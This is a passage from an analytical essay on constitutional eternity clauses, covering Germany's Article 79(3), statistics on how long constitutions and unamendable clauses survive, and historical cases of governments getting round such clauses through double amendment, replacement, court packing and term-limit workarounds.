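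The 2024 case concerned an amendment that excludes parties hostile to the constitution from state funding. It was first used against the far-right party Die Heimat, formerly the NPD. The question was whether the amendment violated the principle of democracy, which normally requires the state to treat parties equally. The Federal Constitutional Court unanimously held that this equality extends only to parties that respect basic democratic principles themselves, so the amendment did not affect the core of democracy that the eternity clause protects. The court excluded Die Heimat from state funding for six years.

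### Does the clause work earlier?

A rule can be effective without a lost court case if politicians avoid proposing what it forbids. There is some evidence that this has happened in Germany, though the evidence is stronger for the clause's effect on how amendments are interpreted than on how they are drafted.

The cases of 1970 and 2004 are the strongest evidence on interpretation. In each, parliament passed an amendment with a two-thirds majority in both chambers that, read literally, allowed secret surveillance without a safeguard the judges considered essential. The Court read the safeguard into the amendment and struck down statutory provisions that lacked it. It did not annul either amendment, but its rulings gave people under police surveillance real protection.

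Article 23, which parliament rewrote in 1992 to govern Germany's part in the European Union, is a good example of how Article 79(3) has influenced drafting. It expressly subjects changes of the EU treaties to Article 79(3) if they alter the content of the Basic Law. According to *German Constitutional Foundations of and Limitations to EU Integration*, an article in the German Law Journal, the Court had already inferred limits on integration from an older provision, and the 1992 amendment wrote those limits into the text.

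The party-funding amendment has a similar history. In January 2017 the Court refused to ban the NPD because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving its aims. According to the research service of Rhineland-Palatinate's state parliament (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 2024), the judges hinted in that ruling that the Basic Law could be changed to allow milder sanctions. The federal parliament made the change that July. Since the amendment followed the Court's own suggestion, it is not surprising that it passed the Court's review seven years later.

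The bugging amendment is evidence to the contrary. Its drafters had the 1970 judgment in front of them, and the clause had been in force for almost half a century, yet they left out any protection for intimate conversation. Any influence the clause had on the drafting was too weak to secure that protection. The dissenters of 2004 noted that late in the process parliament had banned the bugging of talks with lawyers, priests and others bound to secrecy, but for talks with relatives had only restricted the use of recordings as evidence.

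Nobody has measured how many amendments politicians dropped, or never drafted, because of Article 79(3). Researchers could look for evidence in ministry files and in the legal opinions that parliamentary parties commission, but it would still be hard to separate the clause's effect from that of other obstacles. An amendment abolishing the Länder, for instance, would need two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the Länder sit, and they would presumably vote against their own abolition even without an eternity clause.

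### The way out through Article 146

Kommers explains in *The Basic Law* that the drafters of 1949 meant the document to lapse when a reunited Germany replaced it, and avoided the word "constitution" to mark it as provisional. When reunification came in 1990, politicians instead extended the Basic Law to the east. They reworded Article 146 to record that Germany was now united, but kept its provision that a freely adopted constitution would end the Basic Law.

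Michael Hein draws on this change to argue that the clause has been only a constraint since 1990. Before then, he argues, the ban on amendments held only while the country was divided. Since then, Germans have been able to adopt a new constitution at any time.

One problem with this is that a constraint, as Hein defines it, sets a harder procedure, and Article 146 sets no procedure. It does not specify who drafts the new constitution, what majority must approve it or whether a referendum is required. Another is that a new constitution can end any unamendable clause anywhere, as Albania's did in 1928. If the possibility of replacement turns a prohibition into a constraint, few clauses count as prohibitions. The Basic Law is unusual mainly because it states that possibility explicitly.

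Some German lawyers hold that even a constitution adopted under Article 146 must keep the protected principles. They argue that the article's present wording comes from a 1990 amendment, and that amenders cannot authorize others to drop principles they may not change themselves. The Federal Constitutional Court weakened this argument in its Lisbon judgment, where it described Article 146 as confirming a right that existed before the constitution. If so, the amenders of 1990 did not create the right, and the limits on their power do not apply to it.

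The judges expressly left open whether the eternity clause binds the German people when they replace the Basic Law through its own procedure. They gave one reason why it might, which is that dignity, freedom and equality are universal. That reason would cover Article 1 and much of democracy, but not the Länder, since plenty of free countries have no federal system. A new constitution might then be free to make Germany a unitary state but not to abandon human dignity. This answer seems the most defensible in principle, but it has no basis in the wording of Article 79(3), which protects all its items equally.

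The timing of a lawsuit could matter as much as the theory. In 2009 the Court accepted that voters may file a complaint if parliament tries to replace the Basic Law tacitly by giving up German statehood. The Court could presumably hear a similar complaint about a new constitution before it took effect, but afterwards the Court could no longer enforce the Basic Law.

### What one country's record can show

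The German record shows that judges can apply an eternity clause for more than half a century without halting constitutional change. Parliament has amended the Basic Law dozens of times, and the Court has never left it unable to act. The record is much weaker evidence that the clause would withstand a determined attack, because nobody with the necessary votes has attempted one. The majorities behind the amendments of 1968, 1993 and 1998 wanted more surveillance and fewer asylum seekers, not an end to democracy.

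Die Heimat, the only party in these cases that wanted to end the constitutional order, had 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and won 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election. Its lack of support protected the Basic Law far better than any clause did, because an amendment needs two thirds of both chambers.

Germany also fits a wider pattern. *Introduction* (Garlicki and Roznai 2019), an overview of a collection on European eternity clauses, reports legal scholar Ali Acar's finding that where democracy has no serious problems, courts either decline to review the substance of amendments or review them and never strike one down. This pattern does not show whether the clause kept German politics within bounds or whether politics stayed within bounds for other reasons and the clause was rarely needed.

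A hostile majority could pack the court before challenging Article 79(3), or proceed by small steps that each look harmless. Garlicki and Roznai doubt that reviewing amendments helps much in either case. For most of its history the German court was vulnerable to packing, because an ordinary statute set the number of judges and their twelve-year terms, and a simple majority in the Bundestag could have changed it. In December 2024 parliament moved both rules into the Basic Law, so changing them now takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, but Article 79(3) does not protect them from amendment.

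## How long do unamendable clauses survive, and which ones last?

Germany's eternity clause was 77 years old in 2026, which is old for any part of a written constitution. It is harder to say whether that is old for an unamendable clause, because researchers have counted the constitutions with such clauses much more carefully than the clauses that survived.

### How common are the clauses?

Michael Hein's dataset, the broadest count, covers 860 national constitutions from 1776 to the end of 2015. Of those in force at the end of 2015, about four in five had some provision that made particular amendments harder than usual or impossible. These provisions include bans that apply only in wartime or for a few years, and requirements for a larger majority. Outright prohibitions with no time limit are much rarer. Hein found them in 19 of the 57 constitutions then in force in Europe and post-socialist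 Central Asia.

Roznai, who counts only unamendable provisions, found them in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944, 27 per cent of those enacted from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. Of the 742 constitutions he examined, 212 had contained one at some point.

| Constitutions counted | What counts as a clause | Share with a clause |
|---|---|---|
| In force worldwide, end of 2015 | Any extra obstacle to particular amendments | About 80% |
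| In force in Europe and post-socialist Central Asia, end of 2015 | A general prohibition | 33% |
| 742 from all periods | An unamendable provision | 29% |
| Enacted 1989 to 2013 | An unamendable provision | 53% |

Another estimate is 82 out of 192 postwar constitutions, or 43 per cent. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, cites a 2013 article by Roznai that seems to be its source. These figures are easy to confuse with those in the main study of constitutional lifespans, where 192 happens to be the number of constitutions still in force and 82 the number that governments had suspended.

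The figures differ partly because some cover the constitutions in force on a given day and others cover everything drafted over a long period, most of which has since lapsed. Sources also define unamendable clauses differently. Hein classes Germany's clause as a mere constraint from 1990 onward, whereas Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, use it as their "famous" example of an explicit limit on what anyone may amend. Judges in India, Colombia and Slovakia have also recognized limits that no clause in their constitutions mentions. Constitute misses these limits because it records only provisions that the text expressly marks as unamendable.

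### How long do constitutions live?

An unamendable clause lapses with its constitution unless the drafters of the next one adopt it again, so these clauses generally last no longer than the constitutions that contain them.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutions of independent states, excluding the United Kingdom, between 1789 and 2006. Of these, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. The study counted a constitution as ended when it was replaced or suspended, but not when it was amended through the prescribed procedure, however sweeping the change. A double amendment can therefore remove a clause without ending the constitution, so clauses can have shorter lives than the figures for constitutions suggest.

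Nobody knows how long the 192 constitutions still in force will last, but leaving them out would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are. Elkins and colleagues therefore used a survival model, a method borrowed from the study of human mortality, which counts each of these constitutions as having lasted at least until 2006.

By their estimate, half of all constitutions end by age 18, and only 19 per cent reach 50. About 7 per cent last less than two years. The average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The overall average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since. Unamendable clauses have become popular while constitutions have become shorter-lived. Almost all the countries that gained independence from France in Africa, where constitutions have the shortest average lifespan, copied the French ban on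 abolishing the republic.

Elkins and colleagues also give a worldwide mean of 17 years, which is hard to reconcile with their own survival curve. If half of constitutions last more than 18 years and a fifth last more than 50, the mean should be over 20, even without counting the years after 50. The regional averages may be too low for the same reason, so the survival curve is a better guide.

### What makes a constitution last?

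Elkins and colleagues start from a president or prime minister who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader can obey the constitution, bend it by amendment or favourable interpretation, or get rid of it. Wars, coups and other crises increase the temptation. The constitution's survival depends on whether other people would resist and how easily the leader can get the change lawfully.

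Brazilian presidents have got around term limits both by replacing the constitution and by having it amended. The 1934 constitution would have stopped President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. The 1988 constitution also limited presidents to one term, but it allowed amendments by two successive three-fifths votes in the legislature. In the 1990s legislators used that procedure to let the president run again, and the constitution stayed in force.

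Elkins and colleagues estimated how likely an amendment would be under each constitution's procedure in an otherwise average country. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than the mean has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that is one standard deviation harder. Constitutions also last longer if a court can review laws against them, presumably because judges can adapt an old text to new circumstances.

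In democracies, constitutions approved by referendum or by an elected convention last longer. In dictatorships, a referendum makes no difference, probably because voters have no real choice. One exception is West Germany's Basic Law, which has lasted even though its drafters worked under Allied occupation and never put it to a referendum. Detailed constitutions also last slightly longer. This surprised Elkins and colleagues, who had expected long constitutions to be harder to adapt and therefore to fail sooner.

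If rigidity shortens a constitution's life, as the result on flexibility suggests, an unamendable clause may endanger the document that contains it. But the study measured the difficulty of the amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority required, and did not test unamendable clauses separately. If these clauses are dangerous, the broad ones are probably the most dangerous. A ban on restoring the monarchy blocks very little that most politicians want to do. Portugal's original list of fifteen protected items blocked much more, and it lasted thirteen years.

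Drafters could offset the risk by making everything outside the clause easy to amend. Garoupa and Botelho looked for this trade-off in 37 countries, covering the European Union's members at the time and some of their neighbours, and did not find it. Germany and Cyprus, for example, have both difficult amendment procedures and extensive limits on what can be amended, while Denmark has neither.

### The odds of lasting a century

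The simplest assumption is that every constitution has the same chance, *h*, of ending in any year. The share surviving after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. For half to end within 18 years, *h* must be about 3.8 per cent. About 15 per cent would then last 50 years and 2.1 per cent would last 100. A half-life of 19 years changes little, with *h* at 3.6 per cent and 2.6 per cent of constitutions lasting a century.

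The assumption of a constant risk fails at age 50, when Elkins and colleagues estimate that 19 per cent survive, rather than the predicted 15 per cent. Their estimate implies an average risk of only about 3.0 per cent a year between 18 and 50. (Elsewhere the same paper gives the share surviving at 50 as 25 per cent, which would imply a risk of 2.1 per cent a year.) Elkins and colleagues therefore used a Weibull model, in which the hazard rate can rise or fall with age. The share surviving to age *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if *k* equals 1 and falls with age if *k* is smaller. A curve through the two published points has a *k* of about 0.86 and implies that 5 per cent survive to 100.

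The rate might fall for two reasons. Constitutions may get safer with age, as citizens grow attached to them and politicians build careers around them. Or some may have been sturdier from the start, in which case the fragile ones fail first. Suppose half of all constitutions face a risk of 6 per cent every year and the other half 2 per cent. The average risk is 4 per cent at first. By year 50 few of the fragile ones are left, and the average risk among the survivors is 2.4 per cent, although no single constitution has become safer.

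| Age | Estimate from the data | Constant rate | Falling rate | Half at 6%, half at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 50 | 19% | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| 100 | – | 2.1% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The last two columns fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from survival figures alone whether constitutions become more durable with age. Neither column captures the two peaks in risk that appear in the data, at around ten years and again at around thirty-five. Constitutions seem to become safe only as they approach fifty, and too few last beyond that to say much about them. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years.

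It would be worth great effort to get a "permanent" clause through its first few decades if age itself made clauses safer. But if the surviving clauses were durable from the start, drafters should focus on whatever made them durable.

### The missing death rate

Nobody appears to have published the rate at which unamendable clauses fail, whether by deletion, breach or the end of the constitution. Hein's dataset provides raw material for an estimate because it records when amenders deleted, changed or added a clause. A researcher could measure the time from each clause's adoption until someone deletes it, weakens it or replaces the constitution. The researcher would also need to compare these constitutions with others of the same period and region that had no such clause. Hein wrote in 2019 that very little was known about the effects of these clauses, including whether they prolong or shorten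 a constitution's life.

His history of the clauses in Europe mentions eleven national constitutions that contained a general prohibition before the Second World War, of which only Norway's (1814) is still in force. The others are those of Switzerland (1798), France (where the clause dates from 1884), Portugal (1911), Georgia (1921), Turkey (1924), Albania (1925 and 1928) and Greece (1864, 1925 and 1927).

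Few constitutions as old as these eleven survive, so a single survivor is not a poor result. The falling-rate curve in the table predicts about 0.4 survivors among the eleven, with nearly a one-in-three chance of at least one. Norway's survival is therefore weak evidence that unamendable clauses help constitutions last, and the ten failures are no evidence that the clauses do harm. With so few cases, even a large effect in either direction could go unnoticed.

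The count also treats each document separately, although a protected rule can outlast the text that protects it. France, Greece, Portugal and Turkey all lost constitutions that protected the republic from amendment, and all four now have constitutions that protect it again.

Breaches of unamendable clauses are even harder to count than deletions. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments aimed at ending the country's independence or violating its territorial indivisibility. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 involved no constitutional amendment. Suteu calls the crisis a "blunt demonstration of the impotence" of such principles. A researcher checking constitutional texts would count the clause as intact, while one measuring whether Ukraine kept its territory would count it as a failure, even though it restricted only Ukraine's own amendments.

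A clause that is still in the text was not necessarily hard to remove. In practice, legislators can amend most of these clauses (Roznai 2014), so some may have survived only because nobody tried to remove them.

### Four survivors

The best-known long-lived clauses are Norway's ban on amendments that violate the constitution's spirit, the American guarantee of equal votes in the Senate, and the French and Italian bans on abolishing the republic. In 2026, Norway's clause was 212 years old and the American guarantee was 238, counting from when the US Constitution took effect in 1788.

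France's record is less continuous. Monarchists and republicans fought over the form of government for more than a decade after the Second Empire fell in 1870. The republicans won, and in 1884 they banned amendments that would abolish the republic. The ban held for 56 years, until Germany defeated France in 1940 and the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain the power to write a new constitution. His Vichy regime was no longer a republic, and the clause had no effect. France's 1946 constitution restored the ban and its 1958 constitution kept it, so it has now lasted another 80 years. Italy wrote a similar ban into its 1947 constitution, after voters chose a republic over the monarchy.

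Common explanations for such survival are that nobody contested the protected rule, that the wording was too vague to break, or that powerful groups stood to lose from a breach.

### Did anyone want to break them?

The republican clauses in France and Italy have survived in good part because few politicians there today would gain anything by proposing a king. Monarchism was stronger when the clauses were adopted. In 1884 many French people still wanted a monarchy, and in 1946 a large minority of Italian voters had supported keeping theirs. Republicans had recently won in both countries, and support for monarchy then faded. The bans may have helped by making restoration look hopeless, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of monarchists growing old.

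Other countries adopted much the same rule and lost it quickly. Albania's ban on monarchy lasted three years, and the Greek constitution of 1925, which protected the republic, lasted two. Since the clauses were so similar, the difference in how long they survived must come mostly from the politics around them.

Lack of opposition cannot explain why the rule of equal state representation in the Senate has lasted. It gives Wyoming the same two votes as California, and Americans have argued about it since the large and small states bargained over it in 1787.

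### Does vagueness help?

Norway is the obvious evidence that vagueness helps a clause survive. Its clause was first seriously tested within six months. After a short war with Sweden, Norway accepted a union under the Swedish king, and in November 1814 its parliament rewrote the new constitution to allow this. The text changed again when the union ended in 1905. Few changes are more fundamental than giving up a separate monarchy, but amenders could still argue that they had kept to the constitution's "spirit". A clause that named national independence would have had to be changed or openly broken.

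Vague wording is neither sufficient nor necessary for a clause to survive. Greece's constitutions of 1864, 1927, 1952 and 1968 all had clauses modelled on Norway's vague one, and none of the four is still in force. The other three surviving clauses are quite precise. Anyone can tell whether a US state has lost its equal vote in the Senate, or whether France has a king.

Vague wording may keep a breach from being recorded, but it also makes the promise less valuable. Norway's clause was compatible with both independence and union with Sweden, so it gave Norwegians little assurance of either.

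### Who would lose from a breach?

The remaining explanation comes from the theory of self-enforcing constitutions. The political scientists Russell Hardin and Peter Ordeshook argued that a constitution is not really a contract, because no outside party will enforce it. A president who commands the army has little to fear from judges alone. The constitution holds only if enough other powerful people will resist a violation and the president expects them to.

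If everybody confronts the president together, they win, but a lone protester is punished and changes nothing, so people who doubt that others will join them stay at home. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued that a written constitution helps by defining a violation in advance. When the president cancels an election, everyone can see that this is a violation and that everyone else can see it too, which makes it easier to act together.

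Elkins and colleagues compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison understates the difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by staying home even when certain that everyone else will turn out, so knowing where the line is would not help. A written rule can solve the problem only if most people would join a resistance they expected to succeed. Some people will always prefer to let others take the risk, and a constitution can do little about them.

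If a clause works by giving people a common signal to resist, as the theory holds, a precise clause should work much better than an appeal to the constitution's spirit. Norway's vague wording may have helped its clause stay in the text while making it less useful as a defence.

The US Senate fits the theory best. An amendment normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and the approval of three quarters of the states. With fifty states, senators from seventeen can stop a proposal in the Senate, and thirteen states can refuse to ratify it. Small states would lose from a change and have more than enough votes to prevent one. Those votes would protect them even without Article V's exception for the Senate, so the survival of equal representation is little evidence of the exception's effect. The exception adds only that a majority large enough to pass an amendment could not take away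 the equal vote of the few remaining states.

Mexico's single-term limit on presidents, in the constitution of 1917, has mostly held without an unamendable clause. Elkins and colleagues cite it as a model of a rule that leaders obey because they expect resistance. That is a little generous, since Mexico's Congress relaxed the limit in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón could return to the presidency. An assassin killed him before he could take office. Mexico later restored the strict limit, and subsequent presidents left on time even during decades of one-party rule.

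France in 1940 shows how self-enforcement fails. The republic had plenty of supporters, but a foreign army had just defeated the state they would have relied on to defend it, and many of their representatives voted for Pétain. When the balance of power shifted back, France returned to a republican constitution. The clause did not protect the republic during those years, though it gave republicans one more reason to regard Vichy as illegitimate.

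Powerful groups can also keep a clause in force at other people's expense. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Author Interview* on eternity clauses argues that unamendability sometimes disguises the entrenchment of elite privilege or of the majority's identity. Turkey's constitution makes secularism, territorial integrity and the official language unamendable, and the state has repeatedly relied on these protections to ban Kurdish parties. Kurdish politicians contest the rules, but they last because the groups that support them have been stronger.

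Self-enforcement is the most convincing of the three explanations, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Researchers can nearly always find a powerful group that benefited from a surviving clause, or say that the group behind a failed one was not powerful enough. To test the theory, they must identify the group and its means of resistance before they know the outcome. This is easy for the Senate, where the votes are written into the procedure, but much harder for Norway or Italy.

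### Do amendment rules matter?

If a clause's survival depends on who would resist changing it, the wording of amendment rules may matter less than lawyers suppose. Garoupa and Botelho report that the political scientists Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a country's "amendment culture" predicts how often it amends its constitution much better than its formal procedure does. Amendment culture means shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable at all, regardless of the subject of the amendment or the pressure for change. Where people treat the text as close to sacred, even an easy procedure may go unused.

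George Tsebelis, another political scientist, disagrees. He studies significant amendments, because he objects to counting a spelling correction the same as a new system of government, and he looks at democracies, where politicians can be expected to follow the rules. He measures rigidity by the actors whose consent an amendment needs. He argues that a difficult procedure reliably makes significant amendments rare, while an easy one allows them but doesn't make them happen. Countries with easy procedures therefore vary a lot in how often they make significant amendments, and a simple average across all countries can hide the effect of the rules.

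Both positions could be true. Culture could explain much of the difference between two countries with easy amendment procedures, while a hard procedure would still restrain both. *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) reports that most democratic constitutions are revised frequently, contrary to the view among constitutional theorists that a constitution's main purpose is to fix broad principles in place.

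Neither side has separated rules about how to amend from rules about what nobody may amend, and Garoupa and Botelho set out to fill that gap. An unamendable clause should be the extreme case of Tsebelis's argument, since no number of consenting actors is enough to change it. But where a double amendment is possible, the only real obstacle is the ordinary procedure, used first to repeal the clause and then to change what it protected.

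## How do governments get past a clause they may not amend?

Double amendment is one of seven ways governments have got past unamendable clauses. The best evidence on these methods comes from presidential term limits, because many constitutions contain them, some make them unamendable, and a president's time in office is easy to measure. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) traced what happened in 106 countries when a president's last permitted term ran out between 2000 and 2018.

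The routes differ mainly in whose help a government needs.

| Route | How it works | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Double amendment | Legislators change the ban on amendment and then whatever it protected | The majority required for any amendment |
| Replacement | A new constitution takes effect without the old clause | Drafters and usually voters |
| Reinterpretation | Judges decide that the protected rule means something else, or is itself invalid | Most of the judges on the top court |
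| Capture of the guardian | The government changes who sits in the body that could stop it | Whoever controls the appointments |
| Workaround | A leader obeys the rule but keeps power through a successor or another office | A loyal successor or party |
| Non-enforcement | A leader outstays the rule and nobody with power acts | Judges, officials and soldiers who do nothing |
| Seizure by force | Soldiers or rebels take over and suspend the constitution | An armed group |

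### Rewriting the ban

Portugal's 1976 constitution committed the country to becoming a classless society and described nationalizations as "irreversible conquests of the working classes". Its unamendable principles included collective ownership of the main means of production, central planning of the economy and a role for grass-roots committees in local government. By the time Portugal joined the European Community ten years later, its politics had moved a long way from Marxism.

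In 1989 Portugal's parliament deleted the committees from the list. It also replaced central planning with "economic plans" in a mixed economy, and collective ownership with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. Legislators rewrote the list and the economic articles in the same revision (Botelho 2019, *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*). A textbook double amendment takes two successive formal amendments. That would have been slow, because five years must pass between ordinary revisions unless four fifths of parliament vote to start early.

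The revision needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, which in practice meant the votes of the Socialists and the centre-right Social Democrats. The president must sign a constitutional amendment, and the constitution does not allow a referendum on one. Once the two parties had agreed, only a court could have stopped them, and nobody brought a case. Parties proposed further changes to the list in 1992, 1997 and 2005, but none passed.

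Whether the 1989 revision was lawful depends on whether an unamendable clause protects itself. The philosopher Peter Suber examined puzzles of this kind in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). If a clause does not mention itself, drafters could add a second clause that forbids amending the first, but legislators would then remove the second before changing the first. Drafters can stop this regress by writing a clause that lists itself among the things nobody may amend, but a line in the clause will not convince anyone who doubts that the clause is binding.

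Suber argued that logic cannot settle the matter, and that a change becomes law if officials and citizens accept it. He also invented a game, Nomic, in which players take turns changing the rules. Some rules are immutable, but the players can vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable and then amend it in the ordinary way. Nomic therefore allows double amendment but requires a higher majority for the first step, whereas Portugal required only the ordinary two thirds for both.

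Roznai would read every unamendable clause as protecting itself. Botelho replies that if double amendment is forbidden, a country can change an obsolete clause only by adopting a new constitution, which also breaks legal continuity and can do more damage. This argument is persuasive for Portugal, where few people still defended the old economic principles, but a two-thirds majority that wanted to abolish elections could use it too.

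### Starting again

Albania's 1925 constitution did not allow President Ahmet Zogu to turn the republic into a monarchy, so he had the constitution replaced. In 1928 a constituent assembly replaced parliament, proclaimed him King Zog on 1 September and adopted a new constitution that December. He needed deputies who would vote to dissolve parliament and an assembly that would do as he wished. His government ran the elections to the assembly, and he had the backing of Italy, Albania's main foreign patron.

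Congo-Brazzaville's 2002 constitution limited presidents to two seven-year terms and prohibited amending that number. In October 2015, when Denis Sassou Nguesso was nearing the end of his second term, his government held a referendum on a new constitution that allowed three five-year terms. The opposition boycotted the referendum, and security forces broke up protests against it. Sassou Nguesso won another election in 2016. Versteeg and colleagues class the change as an amendment, but they cite two separate constitutions. The difference matters because the old constitution prohibited amending the number of terms.

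A new constitution can help a president get past a term limit even if it keeps the limit, because he can argue that his earlier terms no longer count. Versteeg and colleagues found eight presidents who used this argument, and it worked every time. Evo Morales of Bolivia had reportedly promised during the drafting of the 2009 constitution that he would not stand in 2014. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term, under the old constitution, did not count, and he stood and won.

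Versteeg and colleagues doubt that many presidents replace a constitution just to stay in office, because a constituent assembly is harder to control than a legislature. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe agreed to a new constitution and ended up with the country's first presidential term limits. But a government can avoid this risk by having its own appointees write the draft and asking voters only to approve it. Guinea in 2020 and the Central African Republic in 2023 both did this to replace constitutions that had made presidential term limits unamendable. The Central African referendum, which allAfrica's *Presidential Term Limits Help Protect Democracy* lists among recent evasions, removed the limit altogether, and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra won a third term in December 2025.

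Replacing a constitution can be easier than amending it, since few constitutions set out rules for their own replacement. Rafael Correa of Ecuador lacked the votes in Congress to amend the 1998 constitution, so he asked voters to approve a constituent assembly and got a new constitution instead.

### Changing what the rule means

Article 374 of the 1982 Honduran constitution prevents double amendment by forbidding changes to itself, as well as to the length of the presidential term and the ban on re-election. Under another article, an official who proposes to change the ban on re-election loses office at once and cannot hold another for ten years. Like the Athenians with their silver reserve, the drafters tried to deter people from even proposing a change.

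In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya proposed asking Hondurans whether they wanted a vote on convening a constituent assembly. The courts ruled this illegal, so he called it an "opinion poll" and went ahead. Friedman recounts in *Dead Hand Constitutionalism* that the Supreme Court issued a warrant for his arrest, and on 28 June soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. This also violated the constitution, which forbids expelling a Honduran citizen. Zelaya's opponents suspected him of wanting another term, but Hondurans would have voted on the assembly on the same day that they elected his successor, so he could hardly have used it to stay in office that year.

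Friedman concludes that eternity clauses are dangerous in new democracies, where even a seemingly simple rule can bring soldiers into the presidential palace. That puts a lot of blame on the clause, since Congress and the courts could have refused to recognize the poll, or put Zelaya on trial, without sending him abroad.

Six years later the Supreme Court removed the limit that it had helped to defend. A former president, Rafael Callejas, and fifteen members of Congress had brought cases against it. Versteeg and colleagues set out the reasoning of the ruling, which came in April 2015:

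- Honduras had ratified human rights treaties before 1982, so the drafters of the constitution had to respect the rights in them, including the right to take part in politics.
- A state may restrict those rights only to meet a pressing public need, and only in proportion to it. The judges found no such need in the history of the ban. Even if it had once been proportionate, they thought, it no longer was after ten successful elections.
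- If the constitution and the treaties still conflicted, judges had to apply whichever rule was more favourable to the individual.

The judges set aside part of the original constitution without amending it, which left Article 374 protecting a ban that no longer applied. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had replaced four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber in 2012. Hernández was president of Honduras by 2015 and won a second term in 2017. He had needed only a few judges, and then an electoral authority and an army that accepted their decision.

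Courts in Nicaragua and Bolivia had also cited human rights to remove term limits, or would soon do so. Versteeg and colleagues suggested that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights could undercut these rulings by explaining what the treaty means, but added that a cynic would expect national judges to find another argument. In August 2021 the Inter-American Court published an opinion that there is no human right to indefinite re-election, and in September judges in El Salvador let their president stand again on other grounds.

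El Salvador's constitution forbids amending its articles on alternation in the presidency. It barred anyone who had been president in the "immediately preceding" term from standing, and everyone had taken this to exclude the sitting president. In May 2021 a new legislature, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, dismissed all five constitutional judges and appointed others. The new judges took "immediately preceding" to mean the term before the current one, rather than the current term itself. Bukele was in his first term, so he could stand again, and he won easily in 2024.

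The ruling gave him one more term. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to remove the term limit completely and lengthen the term from five years to six. The legislature could ignore the unamendable clause because it had appointed the judges who might have enforced it.

### Packing the body that guards the rule

South Africa's founding statute of 1909 protected the voting rights of Coloured men in the Cape Province. "Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent. The protection was entrenched, so Parliament could remove it, but only if two thirds of all members voted to do so in a joint sitting of both houses. The National Party, which came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, wanted to take Coloured voters off the common electoral roll but lacked a two-thirds majority.

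In 1951 South Africa's government tried to remove Coloured voters from the common roll by an ordinary act, which the country's highest court held void. In 1955 the government increased the number of judges who heard constitutional cases to eleven, then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, using a selection method that heavily favoured the governing party. The new senators gave the government the two-thirds majority it needed, and it removed the Coloured voters from the roll in 1956. The enlarged court upheld the scheme in 1957, with one judge dissenting.

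The South African government had followed the special procedure exactly. It could do so because the statute protected the voters and the two-thirds rule but let a simple majority decide who sat in the Senate. The government created the missing votes without having to persuade anyone, whereas in Portugal the two-thirds requirement had forced the largest party to bargain with its main opponent.

Niger's president Mamadou Tandja tried to get past an unamendable term limit by replacing the constitution. The 1999 constitution allowed presidents two five-year terms, and his second was due to end in 2009. In May of that year he announced a referendum that would give him three more years in office, during which the country would adopt a new constitution without term limits. The constitutional court advised that this was illegal, and Tandja then dissolved parliament. When the court formally ruled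 against him in June, he disbanded it, appointed new judges and began to rule by decree.

Niger held the referendum in August 2009. The opposition boycotted it, and the government reported 90 per cent approval. Versteeg and colleagues think President Mamadou Tandja probably chose such an elaborate plan because the presidential term limit was unamendable. The plan also gave his opponents nine months to organize. Trade unions and other groups protested, the regional bloc of West African states suspended Niger, and the United States and the European Union froze aid. Tandja had managed without parliament and the judges, but the army deposed him in February 2010.

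### Keeping to the letter

A president can also leave on time and hand the job to a successor he expects to control. Versteeg and colleagues call this the faithful agent approach. Vladimir Putin is the successful example. Russia's constitution allowed only two consecutive terms, so in 2008 he backed Dmitry Medvedev for president and became prime minister. He remained the more powerful of the two and returned to the presidency in 2012.

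Few presidents can find a stand-in like Dmitry Medvedev, who held Russia's presidency between Vladimir Putin's terms. Daniel arap Moi of Kenya picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor in 2002 because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior politicians he had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won the election.

Guatemala's constitution makes unamendable its bans on re-electing a president and on electing a sitting president's close relatives to succeed him. In 2011 these bans prevented both President Álvaro Colom and his wife, Sandra Torres, from standing. The couple divorced, but the electoral tribunal still refused to register her. A lower court briefly sided with her, but the country's top judges agreed that the couple had divorced only to get round the rule. The workaround failed because the judges considered the rule's purpose as well as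 its wording.

Governments can also get around a clause by moving power to another office. Armenia adopted a parliamentary system in 2015, during Serzh Sargsyan's last term as president. In April 2018 he became prime minister, an office without a term limit, but mass protests forced him to resign within a week.

### Letting the date pass

The Democratic Republic of Congo has an unamendable limit of two five-year presidential terms. Joseph Kabila's second term ended in December 2016, but he stayed in office for two more years without trying to change the limit. The electoral commission reported that it could not register voters in time for an election, and the constitutional court had already ruled that a president stays in office until a successor takes over. The police put down the protests. Elections took place in December 2018, and Kabila left office the following month.

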